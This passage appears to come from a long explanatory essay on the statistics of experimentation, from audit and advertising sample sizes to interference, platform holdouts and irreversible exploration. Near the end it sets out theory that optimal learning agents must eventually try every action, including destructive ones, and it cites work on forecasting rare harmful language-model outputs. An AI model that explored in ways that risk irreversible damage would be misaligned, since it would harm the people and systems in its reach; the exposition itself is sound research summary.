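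The latest official figures are therefore for 2022. The IRS projected that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion on time that year. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022* puts the amount still unpaid after late payments and enforcement at $606 billion.

Even these figures contain little new information about taxpayers' behavior. The latest full estimate covers 2014 to 2016, and the IRS published it only in October 2022. According to GAO, the IRS's figures for later years are projections based on behavior observed earlier. For 2020 and 2021, the IRS generally assumed that people complied at the same rates as in 2014 to 2016 and applied those rates to newer tax data. The projected tax gap can therefore grow with the economy, but it can't show whether people have started to cheat more because they expect fewer audits.

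New tax rules create a more immediate need for random audits. In 2025 Congress introduced a deduction for overtime pay and, for the first year, excused employers from reporting the amounts that qualify. By mid-April 2026, 25 million filers had claimed the deduction. In *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*, Holtzblatt (2026) told Congress that this was far more than the Tax Policy Center had estimated would benefit, and raised concerns about intentional and accidental errors. Random audits could show how many claims are wrong, but Holtzblatt expects no reliable data on compliance before the deduction expires at the end of 2028.

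## How large a random sample must be

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving them takes four times as many audits. The IRS has cut its fully random audits to about a tenth of their original number, which by itself makes standard errors about three times as large.

The same arithmetic limits any exploration budget. Suppose a shop with N customers sends discounts to most of them but exempts a share p, picked at random, as a holdout. If spending has a standard deviation of σ in both groups, the variance of the difference between their averages is

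σ²/(Np) + σ²/(N(1 − p)).

When p is small, the first term dominates, so the variance grows as 1/p. With a million customers and a standard deviation of $10, the shop gets these results:

| Share in the holdout | Customers in the holdout | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 2 cents |
| 10% | 100,000 | 3.3 cents |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 cents |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 32 cents |

If the discounts raise average spending by 20 cents, a 1% holdout has only about an even chance of showing a statistically significant difference, although the shop has data on a million people.

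### Noisy outcomes

A firm can choose at random who sees an online ad and then track what each person buys, but even a very large experiment can leave the return on advertising uncertain. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 such experiments with large US retailers and brokerages. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and most reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was still more than 100 percentage points wide, wide enough to include both a 50% loss and a 50% profit.

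An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), illustrates the difficulty with a typical campaign that costs 14 cents per person. If half of each sale is profit, the ads must raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. But sales average $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. With a million people in each group, the standard error is about 11 cents. The firm can probably tell that the ads raised sales, but an 11-cent difference in sales changes the return by 38 percentage points, so it can't tell whether the ads paid for themselves. Reliably distinguishing a 25% return from breaking even would take about 21 million people in each group.

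Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and none could do so for a 10% return. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to reliably detect a 10% return.

Ordinary sales records are no substitute for randomization. In another of Lewis and Rao's examples, an ad costs half a cent per viewer and each extra purchase earns $30, so the ad breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the firm targets people who were already one percentage point more likely to buy, that difference between viewers and non-viewers is 60 times the effect the firm wants to measure.

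Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give a rule of thumb for planning experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 16σ²/δ².

They applied it to a published claim that rounded buttons on a website raise the click rate by 55%. That claim came from a test with 919 visits and a click rate of about 7%. Detecting a 2% relative increase in that rate would take more than 516,000 users per group. The average successful change to Airbnb's search raised bookings by 0.3%, and detecting an effect that small on the click rate would take about 23 million users per group. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the button test on three websites, with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users each, and found increases of 0.16% to 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.

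With 919 visits, an increase had to be at least about 50% to count as significant. A controller that runs many tiny experiments and acts only on significant results will therefore tend to act on flukes and overestimates.

### Rare events

If an action has caused no harm in n random trials, the harm may still be too rare to have shown up. If the chance of harm is p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at the 95% level makes this equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

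p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, showing that a harm happens less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a single case. If probes make up 1% of a controller's decisions, it must make about 300 million decisions to run that many probes.

Even a safe action can fail this test. If the true rate is one in two million, the chance of seeing no event in three million trials is only 22%. Comparing two actions takes even more trials. Under Kohavi and colleagues' formula, it takes about 24 million trials in each group to detect that an action doubles the rate of a harm from one to two in a million.

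Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on their study, a company would have to drive the cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Measuring near misses can reduce the sample size needed. An AI language model's answers vary at random, so a request that got a safe answer in one test might get a harmful one once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability for each test request, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest to estimate how risky the worst request in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 requests to forecast misuse across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true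 risk 86% of the time.

The method assumes that test requests resemble real ones, and that the pattern among the riskiest requests continues beyond the tested range. The tester must also be able to measure the system's probabilities, either by repeating a request or by reading the model's output probabilities. The method wouldn't work for measuring a drug's risk to one patient, for example, because a hospital can't treat the same patient 10,000 times to see how often the drug would do harm.

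### Long sequences of choices

Suppose the shop decides each week whether to offer a customer a discount, and wants to know how well one particular 20-week series of decisions would work. If it flips a coin every week, each customer has a one in 1,048,576 (2²⁰) chance of getting that series, so a million customers would provide about one example. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the data needed to evaluate a policy by reweighting past results can double with each additional decision.

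Small departures from the usual policy are much easier to evaluate. If the shop normally offers no discounts but makes an exception 10% of the time, the chance that it offers discounts in exactly two particular weeks out of 20 is 0.1² × 0.9¹⁸, or about one in 670.

A controller can also avoid the problem if its current situation captures everything relevant about the past. In the heated room, if today's indoor temperature and weather determine what a unit of heating will do, the controller can learn from every similar day, whatever it did before. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) uses this idea to reweight single pairs of situation and action instead of whole histories. With ten situations and two actions, there are only 20 pairs.

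The saving can be enormous, but it isn't guaranteed. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that, over a limited number of steps, such methods don't always have a lower variance than reweighting whole histories. The shop's customers may also remember past discounts and wait for the next one, in which case the record of this week's situation must include what they remember.

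### Removing predictable noise

Much of the variation in an experiment is predictable, and the experimenter can subtract it. A common method is CUPED, short for "controlled experiment using pre-experiment data". *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) gives the adjusted average for the treated group as

Ȳ₁ − θ(X̄₁ − X̄),

where Ȳ₁ is the group's average outcome, X̄₁ is its average on some earlier measure, such as last month's spending, and X̄ is everyone's average on that measure. If the treated customers happened to be big spenders already, the adjustment lowers their result. It introduces no bias, because random assignment makes X̄₁ and X̄ equal on average. The main requirement is that the experiment can't have affected X. With the best θ, the variance falls by the square of the correlation between X and the outcome.

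In the advertising experiments, adjusting for past sales reduced the variance by up to 40%, equivalent to making the sample 1.67 times as large. A 50% reduction would be equivalent to doubling the sample, but Lewis and Rao point out that it cuts the standard error by only 29%. Cutting the standard error to a tenth would require predicting 99% of the variation. In *CUPED on Steroids*, Pankratev and Arora (2026) add more past data to the method for experiments that switch groups of users back and forth between two policies. They also derive an upper limit on what any such adjustment can save.

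Prediction-powered inference extends the idea to people whose outcomes nobody has measured. Suppose a model predicts that a platform's ten million users would rate it 7.0 on average. In a random sample of 1,000 users, the model predicts an average of 7.2, but their actual ratings average 6.8. The model's predictions are 0.4 too high on average in the sample, so subtracting 0.4 from 7.0 gives a corrected estimate of 6.6 for all users. The random sample is needed only to estimate the model's error, which usually varies less than the ratings.

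If the model explains a share R² of the variation, n observations are as informative as about n/(1 − R²) observations without the model. A model that explains half the variation therefore roughly halves the sample needed, according to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

Actual savings have been smaller. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the method on 83 questions from two large US surveys, with census data on a much larger group of people. Models trained on survey data made estimates of averages as precise as those from samples about 7% to 12% larger, and large language models helped less. Wei and Zhu consider these figures conservative and think better data and models could improve them. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models*, combined predictions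 from several AI models with results from randomized experiments, and needed up to 20% fewer participants for the same precision.

A biased model doesn't bias these estimates, because the random sample corrects it. The tax audit method that chose a tenth of its returns at random lacked this correction because it relied on a model for its estimate. But prediction-powered inference assumes that the sample and the larger group represent the same population. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the model must not be trained on the observations used to correct it, or its errors will look too small and the confidence intervals will be too narrow.

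### Putting the sample where it helps most

An adaptive design uses early results to decide where to collect more data. One version, Neyman allocation, assigns people to groups in proportion to the standard deviation of each group's outcomes. If two groups have standard deviations of 3 and 1, splitting N people equally gives a variance of 20/N in the estimated difference between their means. Assigning three quarters of the people to the noisier group lowers the variance to 16/N, so the experimenter needs 20% fewer people for the same precision. If both groups are equally noisy, the method doesn't reduce the number of people needed.

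The experimenter has to estimate the standard deviations from a pilot, and estimates from a small pilot can be far off. If nobody in one group of the pilot buys anything, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the rule assigns nobody to that group in the main experiment. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) counts the loss of efficiency as infinite when a pilot leads to such an extreme split. In seven test settings in *Target-Weighted Neyman Allocation* (2026), the error of a standard form of the method ranged from 29% lower to 31% higher than that of uniform allocation.

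### Measuring something sooner

A surrogate is an early outcome that stands in for a later one, such as a week's activity on a platform for activity six months later. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind a standard method. First, the short experiment must have no hidden link between treatment and outcomes, which randomization ensures. Second, the treatment must affect the later outcome only through the surrogates. Third, the relation between surrogates and later outcomes must be the same in the experiment as in the older data used to estimate it.

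*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from experts at 15 online platforms and four universities. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months, which suggests that most such tests can be about six weeks shorter. But Facebook once turned off several content-quality measures, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most metrics, but after two years they were less active.

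A controller can also make a surrogate useless by optimizing for it. One expert gave the example of a platform that learns that people active after seven days tend to stay, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven then rises, but people are no more likely to stay. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, even for checking whether a surrogate works.

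### What a larger controller gains

A sample of a million people is 10% of a platform with ten million users but only 0.1% of one with a billion. The larger platform can therefore measure average effects on individuals just as precisely while probing a much smaller share of its users. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Lewis and Rao expect the largest web publishers to gain an advantage over smaller ones, because only the largest have enough users to run informative advertising experiments.

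Scale also helps with rare harms to individuals, since three million probes are only 0.03% of ten billion decisions. But adding users doesn't shorten a two-year experiment, and Sigerson and colleagues report that many organizations have too few long experiments to learn good surrogates from them.

More users don't help much when the outcome depends on conditions they share. Suppose a platform introduces a policy in 20 countries chosen at random and compares them with 20 others. If national events move each country's average outcome up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the comparison is at least 2 × √(2/20), or 0.63 points. That minimum is the same whether each country has a million users or a hundred million. Growth can even reduce the number of useful comparisons if the platform replaces local rivals that used different policies.

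A central bank's policy reaches the whole economy at once, which leaves no comparison group. The bank can vary its policy at random over time, but ten years contain only 40 quarters. With 20 quarters under each of two policies, Kohavi and colleagues' formula implies that the bank can reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.9 standard deviations of the quarterly outcome. Even that is optimistic, because a change in interest rates affects the economy for many quarters, so neighboring quarters are not independent trials. A government testing a way to cool the climate would have the same problem, because there is only one atmosphere and the climate responds much more slowly than the economy.

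## When the control group is also affected by the controller

A controller can get the wrong answer even with a large comparison group if its policy also affects that group. Suppose a program gives each participant 2 units and takes 1 from each non-participant. A lottery decides who takes part, so the two groups start out alike, and afterwards they differ by 3. But each participant has gained only 2, and if half the population takes part, the average gain is 0.5 per person. If the program took 2 from each non-participant, the groups would differ by 4 and the average gain would be zero.

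Statisticians call this interference, which means that treating some people changes the outcomes of others, including those in the comparison group. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the 3 more precise. To find the 2 and the 1 separately, the analyst needs people in a place that the program doesn't reach. A randomized holdout doesn't provide them, because its members live among people still subject to the controller's policy. It shows what happens when the controller exempts a few people, which can be very different from what would happen without the controller.

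Interference can also make a policy look weaker than it is. *Social influence and political mobilization* analyzes a Facebook experiment during the 2012 US presidential election, in which some users saw a banner about voting. Each close friend who saw the banner raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.1 percentage points. A user who didn't see it but had ten close friends who did would be about one percentage point more likely to vote. Comparing users with and without the banner would miss this increase.

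### Job counseling in France

The French government paid private agencies up to €2,100 per person to help young graduates find stable jobs. A common worry about such programs is displacement, where participants take jobs that other applicants would have got. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used two lotteries to measure it. The first set the share of eligible job seekers offered counseling in each of 235 local labor markets at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The second picked who would get the offer within each market.

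After eight months, people offered counseling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas who weren't offered it. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have reported this gap as the benefit. But the people who weren't offered counseling were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas with no counseling. Compared with people in those areas, the people offered counseling were only about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job, so most of the 2.5-point gap came from harm to the comparison group.

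According to J-PAL, a research network that summarized the trial, displacement reached 7.7 points in the most competitive job markets, and the advantage of an offer disappeared after twelve months. Only 35% of the people with an offer enrolled, so the other 65% faced tougher competition without extra help.

The 2.1-point estimate of displacement is uncertain. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level. One would also expect displacement to grow with the share of people counseled, but Crépon and colleagues could not show that it did. They think the trial may have been too small. They also had no data on job seekers who weren't eligible, such as people with less education, who may also have lost jobs to the graduates. They conclude that the program created very few jobs for its cost.

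### Holdouts on a platform

Platforms often exempt a few users from a policy for months or years to measure its long-run effects. In *More on experimental equilibrium effects* (2023), the blogger squidgetx, a former employee of a social media company, describes an internal report that used such a test to defend the company's ranking algorithm. The company had turned off ranking for a small share of users for a few weeks. Those users spent less time on the platform and scrolled past more posts.

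The blogger objects that the algorithm had already influenced what people posted. If an algorithm picks out the best posts, people lose nothing by also posting many mediocre ones, and users without ranking have to scroll through them all. On a platform that had never ranked posts, people might have posted less and better.

Users adapt as well. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how Google Search users learn to ignore ads, which they call ads blindness. In one design, a random group sees more ads than another for some weeks, and then both groups see the same number. If the first group then clicks less often, its members have learned to ignore ads. Another design compares people who see the extra ads every day with people picked afresh each day to see them, who have had little chance to learn.

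This learning can reverse the result of a short test. Suppose showing more ads raises revenue by 10% at first, but users gradually become 12% less likely to click. Revenue ends up at 1.10 × 0.88 ≈ 0.97 of its original level, a loss of about 3%. After mobile experiments in 2013 and similar studies, Google halved the number of search ads it showed on mobile devices, and Hohnhold and colleagues report large gains in measures of user experience.

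These designs measure how individuals adapt, but not how the rest of the market does. Advertisers may bid differently once half the slots are gone, and an experiment on a small share of users can't show this.

Facebook has run a much longer holdout. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a nine-year experiment in which a random 0.5% of users never saw ads. Collis and coauthors offered users money to give up Facebook for a while, and found no significant difference in how much users with and without ads valued it. But the users without ads were using a service that everyone else's ads paid for, so the comparison shows how much ads bother a user but little about what Facebook would be like without advertising income.

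### The 2020 election experiments

Some of the largest experiments on social media and politics have the same limitation. During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics to change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. One experiment, by Guess and colleagues, included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Some got a chronological feed, while the rest kept the usual algorithm. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

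*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a sister experiment on 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, the researchers reduced the share of content from politically like-minded sources from 54% to 36% for three months, and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports a third experiment, in which the researchers paid some users $150 to stay off one of the platforms for six weeks and found effects on polarization close to zero.

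Nyhan and colleagues changed the feeds of about one in 20,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly US users at the time and left everyone else's the same. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) notes that people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds the algorithm had ranked. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that removing many users, or a whole platform, could change how people get information and what news outlets cover.

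The three feed experiments that Meta published in 2023 found effects on affective polarization (roughly, how much people dislike the other party) of less than 0.03 standard deviations. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, because they change one person's feed slightly, for a short time, and leave friends and family unaffected. An effect of 0.03 would then imply a total of 0.3 to 0.6, compared with a rise in US polarization of 1.1 over 40 years. Cunningham still doubts that social media caused most of the rise, since the rise began long before social media and many other countries have seen no similar increase.

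Facebook also changed the comparison group's feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the algorithm around the election, meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had reported, without mentioning these changes, that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Using a different dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election.

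If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and had no effect on chronological feeds, then without them the algorithmic feed would have contained about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41%. The correction could well be smaller, because the experiment began weeks before the election and Meta withdrew some of the measures before the experiment ended. It could also be larger if misinformation was surging at the time and the measures held it back. Bagchi and colleagues also defined untrustworthy content differently.

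Jackson (2024) reports in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that the original researchers stand by their methods and results and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. The researchers' article did say that a different ranking system might have given different results. Because they assigned feeds at random, their comparison remains valid for the algorithm Facebook was using that autumn. It is much weaker evidence about Facebook's usual algorithm, which is how readers had interpreted it.

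Outsiders can't easily correct for the changes, because Meta has never published the full list or the dates. A leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write describes only 12 of the 63. David Lazer, one of the project's academics, told Northeastern Global News that the measures had dramatic effects but that nobody can say which ones mattered.

Newer experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find political effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave users an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions in a conservative direction, while switching it off had no comparable effect. One reason was that the algorithm led users to follow new political accounts, which they kept following after it was switched off. People who have just left the algorithm are therefore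 a poor substitute for people who never had it, and the Meta experiments relied on people who had just left.

Another team used a browser extension to alter X's feed without the company's help. Science Media Centre Spain reports in *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that 1,256 volunteers took part for ten days during the 2024 campaign, and that seeing more or less hostile political content changed their polarization. This method makes researchers less dependent on a platform's cooperation, but it still changes the feeds of only a few scattered people.

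### Whole groups and whole periods

The usual remedy for interference is to randomize clusters, such as cities or groups of friends, instead of individuals. If nearly all of a person's competitors or friends are in the same cluster, an untreated cluster shows what happens without the policy. This makes estimates less precise, because the experiment has only as many independent comparisons as it has clusters.

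Treating one cluster can also affect others. If people in an untreated city compete for jobs with people in a treated one nearby, there is some displacement in the untreated city too. Larger clusters reduce this spillover, but there are fewer of them to compare.

A controller with only one cluster can switch its policy on and off for everyone (a switchback design), but effects carry over from one period to the next. In the room whose walls hold heat, a unit of heating adds 2 degrees today, 1 tomorrow and half a degree the day after, so an extra unit every day eventually adds 3.5 degrees. Suppose the controller instead adds the extra unit every other day. On days with the extra unit, the room is 2.5 degrees warmer than it would otherwise be (2 from today and 0.5 from two days ago). On the days between, it is 1 degree warmer because of the previous day's heating. The difference between the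 two kinds of day is 1.5 degrees, less than half the true effect of 3.5.

If the controller switches every ten days and ignores the first two days of each run, it gets the right answer, 3.5. But it throws away a fifth of its data and completes only one comparison every 20 days. If a policy's effects last for years, as when people choose careers or firms build factories, a single comparison could take decades.

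### Small price changes in a large market

In some markets, a controller can work out the effect of applying a policy to everyone by experimenting on individuals. In *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019), Wager and Xu consider a platform that wants to know what would happen if it paid all its suppliers slightly more. It could change everyone's pay from day to day, but it learns much faster by paying different suppliers slightly different amounts at the same time. If equal numbers of suppliers get small raises and small cuts, the market as a whole hardly changes.

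Suppose a taxi platform's customers want a fixed number of rides, and drivers work hours in proportion to what they earn per hour. If the platform pays some drivers 1% more per ride than others, those drivers will work 1% more hours. But if it gives everyone the 1% raise, total hours rise by only about 0.5%, because each driver then gets 0.5% fewer rides per hour and hourly earnings also rise by only 0.5%. An experiment that raises pay for only some drivers measures the 1% response, and a model of how rides are shared among drivers gives the 0.5% response.

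*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* extends this approach to other policies in a single large market. Each person's treatment has a negligible effect on prices, so an ordinary randomized trial measures the direct effect. Small random differences in the prices people face show how supply and demand respond to price, and the analyst can use those responses to calculate the spillovers. This requires that people affect one another only through prices the analyst can observe, so it wouldn't work for friends who share political posts.

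Such methods cost little because the changes are small, but this also limits what a platform can learn from them. It can measure the effect of a slightly higher payment, but not what drivers and customers would do if it closed or had three rivals.

### Why a comparison can cost control

To learn the effect of a policy that covers a whole system, a controller usually needs places or institutions that the policy doesn't reach. In the earlier example, a platform compared 20 countries with 20 others, and the standard error was at least 0.63 points. A government whose 40 regions vary as much as those countries can match that only by exempting half of them from its policy. Exempting four at random gives a standard error of about 1.1 points, and exempting one gives about 2.0. The exploration budget is now the number of regions over which the government gives up control.

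A formal exemption may not be enough if the government can end it at any time, because firms and officials in the exempt region will plan for that. The government can also change conditions there halfway through an experiment, as Facebook did with its feed. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, quotes an outside observer who described the Meta project as "independence by permission", and the same would often be true of an exempt region.

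Even a fully independent region is a poor comparison if controlled regions strongly affect it. For example, a small country that trades mostly with a large neighbor is affected by that neighbor's interest rates and trade rules. As a controller's influence grows, the places outside its control can become less useful for comparison even if their number stays the same.

Real independence also makes random assignment harder. Regions that choose their own policies do so partly in response to their own conditions, so their data are endogenous, like the thermostat's. The French trial could randomize because one government had authority over the program in all 235 areas. A controller can get some of the benefits of both independence and random assignment by choosing regions by lot, releasing them from its control, and leaving them alone for a fixed number of years. This requires the controller to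 give up more than it would in the centrally run pilots common in China, where the center keeps its authority over the places that try the policy.

### Whether independent regions experiment well

Regions left to themselves may not produce the information a central government wants. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) models districts that decide whether to experiment and with which policy. Each can copy what works elsewhere, so each would prefer that others do the experimenting. In the model, it would be best for all if districts tried similar policies, because everyone could then use the results. Independent districts instead make their policies too different, to discourage others from waiting and copying.

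Suppose, for example, that each of two regions can run an experiment that costs 3 and has an even chance of finding a policy worth 10 to that region. If one region experiments and the policy would be worth 10 to the other region too, the other does best to wait. It gets 5 on average by waiting, and its own experiment would add only 2.5, less than the 3 it costs, because it helps only if the first one fails.

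Now suppose the first region tailors its policy to local needs, so that a success is worth only 2 to its neighbor. Copying is now worth 1 on average, so the neighbor runs its own tailored experiment. The first region's gain rises from 2 to 2.5, because it can copy its neighbor if its own experiment fails. But the two regions' combined gain is 5, compared with 7 if one had run a widely useful experiment and 9 if both had.

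Callander and Harstad's solution is to let districts experiment first and have the central government impose a common policy afterwards. Districts then compete to have their own policy chosen, which can give them a reason to experiment and to try policies that would suit others. In this model, the central government can keep its power, but it has to wait before using it, and districts have to believe that it will wait.

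A comparison therefore requires only temporary independence, at least for a question that needs answering only once. But once every district has the same policy, the government can no longer compare them. If conditions then change, as they do in the drifting markets that Keskin and Zeevi studied, it can't tell from its own districts whether another policy would now work better, unless it lets some of them set their own policies again.

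## Experiments whose results cannot be undone

A government that has imposed one policy everywhere can usually lift it in some districts if it needs a comparison. But some experiments, such as one that wipes out a species, cannot be undone.

The usual guarantees for exploration ignore the possibility that an experiment's results cannot be undone. In the square-root law for regret, for example, each probe worsens performance slightly and its effects then die away, so a controller that starts badly can still do well over a million periods. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most methods with such guarantees essentially try every kind of behavior and see what works. This is safe only if the agent can recover from any mistake. Researchers may assume that a single action can do only limited damage, that someone regularly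 returns the agent to its starting point, or that the agent can get from any state to any other (ergodicity).

Without some extra assumption, no method can guarantee a good result. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent can only guess which is which.

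### An agent that has to try everything

A more modest goal is to do as well as possible from wherever the agent has ended up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even this goal is dangerous. Their agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 in each period. The value of a policy is its average expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually brings the gap between its value and the best value available from its current position to zero, with probability 1, in every environment a computer could simulate. A weakly optimal agent only has to bring the gap's average over time to zero. An agent in a trap meets both standards, because no policy could do better from inside the trap.

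The theorem relies on the "No Heaven" assumption that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1. The agent therefore never gets so much reward that it can stop looking for more.

Suppose the agent has pulled a lever ten times and decides never to pull it again. Its experience also fits a world identical to the true one except that the eleventh pull brings maximum rewards forever. A computer could simulate that world too, so the agent has to do well in it and must pull the lever again. The same argument applies after every later pull, so the agent must pull the lever infinitely often. It must also carry out every other computable plan infinitely often, in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

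Now take any event that some plan would cause with a chance of at least ε whenever a certain situation comes up. If ε is 1%, the chance that the event still hasn't happened is at most 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000, and it tends to zero as the attempts continue. The event can fail to happen only if the opportunities stop. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, every conceivable event either happens or becomes inaccessible. (For a weakly optimal agent, opportunities may continue, but not in a steady share of periods.)

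If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either ends up destroyed or loses any real chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find a way to destroy itself. The theorem also applies to the destruction of anything else within the agent's reach.

Exploring less and less doesn't avoid the problem. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Its chance of exploring approaches zero, but it never stops exploring permanently. Similarly, an agent that explores with probability 1/t in period t explores only about 14 times in the first million periods, but the total grows without limit.

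However, the theorem gives no timetable. If each of those explorations had a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent would have an 87% chance of surviving the first million periods, and that chance would take about 10³⁰ periods to fall to 50%. Such simple exploration isn't enough for asymptotic optimality in every computable environment, so an agent that achieves it might be destroyed much sooner.

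The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that merely maximize expected reward given their beliefs, because they can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays ½. Another pays nothing until an unknown date and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the date never comes. The agent discounts the future by 10% per period. Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.50 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it in period 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever pay is only 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent gives up and may miss a large permanent gain, but it doesn't have to try everything.

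### What waiting is worth

Such an agent has to weigh what it might learn against what it might lose. Economists studied a version of this problem in the 1970s. Suppose an irreversible act brings a gain of 20 or a loss of 10, with equal chance. Acting now is worth 5 on average. If the controller can find out first, it acts only in the good case, which is worth ½ × 20 = 10. The information is therefore worth 5. If X is the payoff from acting and doing nothing pays zero, the value of the information is

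E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0),

which is never negative. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the option to postpone a business investment has a value of the same form, and that neither result depends on disliking risk.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs generally justifies restricting it to some extent. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often. In the example above, such a planner would compare 5 with zero and act immediately.

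Waiting isn't always better. If the possible loss were 1 instead of 10, acting now would be worth 9.5, and a delay that lost more than 0.5 would be a mistake. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that delay achieves nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved, and that it can do irreversible damage, as when the climate keeps warming while governments wait. It also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

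So far the controller has lost nothing by getting the information. Suppose it can get it only through a probe that has a 1% chance of destroying something worth 1,000. The probe's expected loss is 10, twice what the information is worth. Probing first is then worth 10 − 10 = 0, which is worse than the average of 5 from acting blindly, provided that acting doesn't endanger the same thing.

The probe would be worthwhile if its risk were below 0.5%. But by the rule of three, it takes about 600 harmless trials to show that the risk is that low. If the true risk were 0.5%, those trials would have a 95% chance of destroying the thing. The controller therefore needs some other evidence that the probe is safe, such as tests on expendable copies.

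Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish between information that people can get without acting and information that comes only from acting. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore field is worth developing. The case for acting is stronger when it is the only way to learn. Suppose that carrying out a share f of the irreversible act reveals whether the rest is worthwhile. The expected value is then 5f + 10(1 − f), or 10 − 5f. A 10% trial gives 9.5, close to the 10 from learning without acting, while a 90% trial gives only 5.5. Fisher and Hanemann think that most uncertainty about environmental costs can be reduced without acting. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without clearing any land.

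### Using up the evidence

Clearing the forest would also end that research. An irreversible act can thus both damage the system and destroy something people could have studied later.

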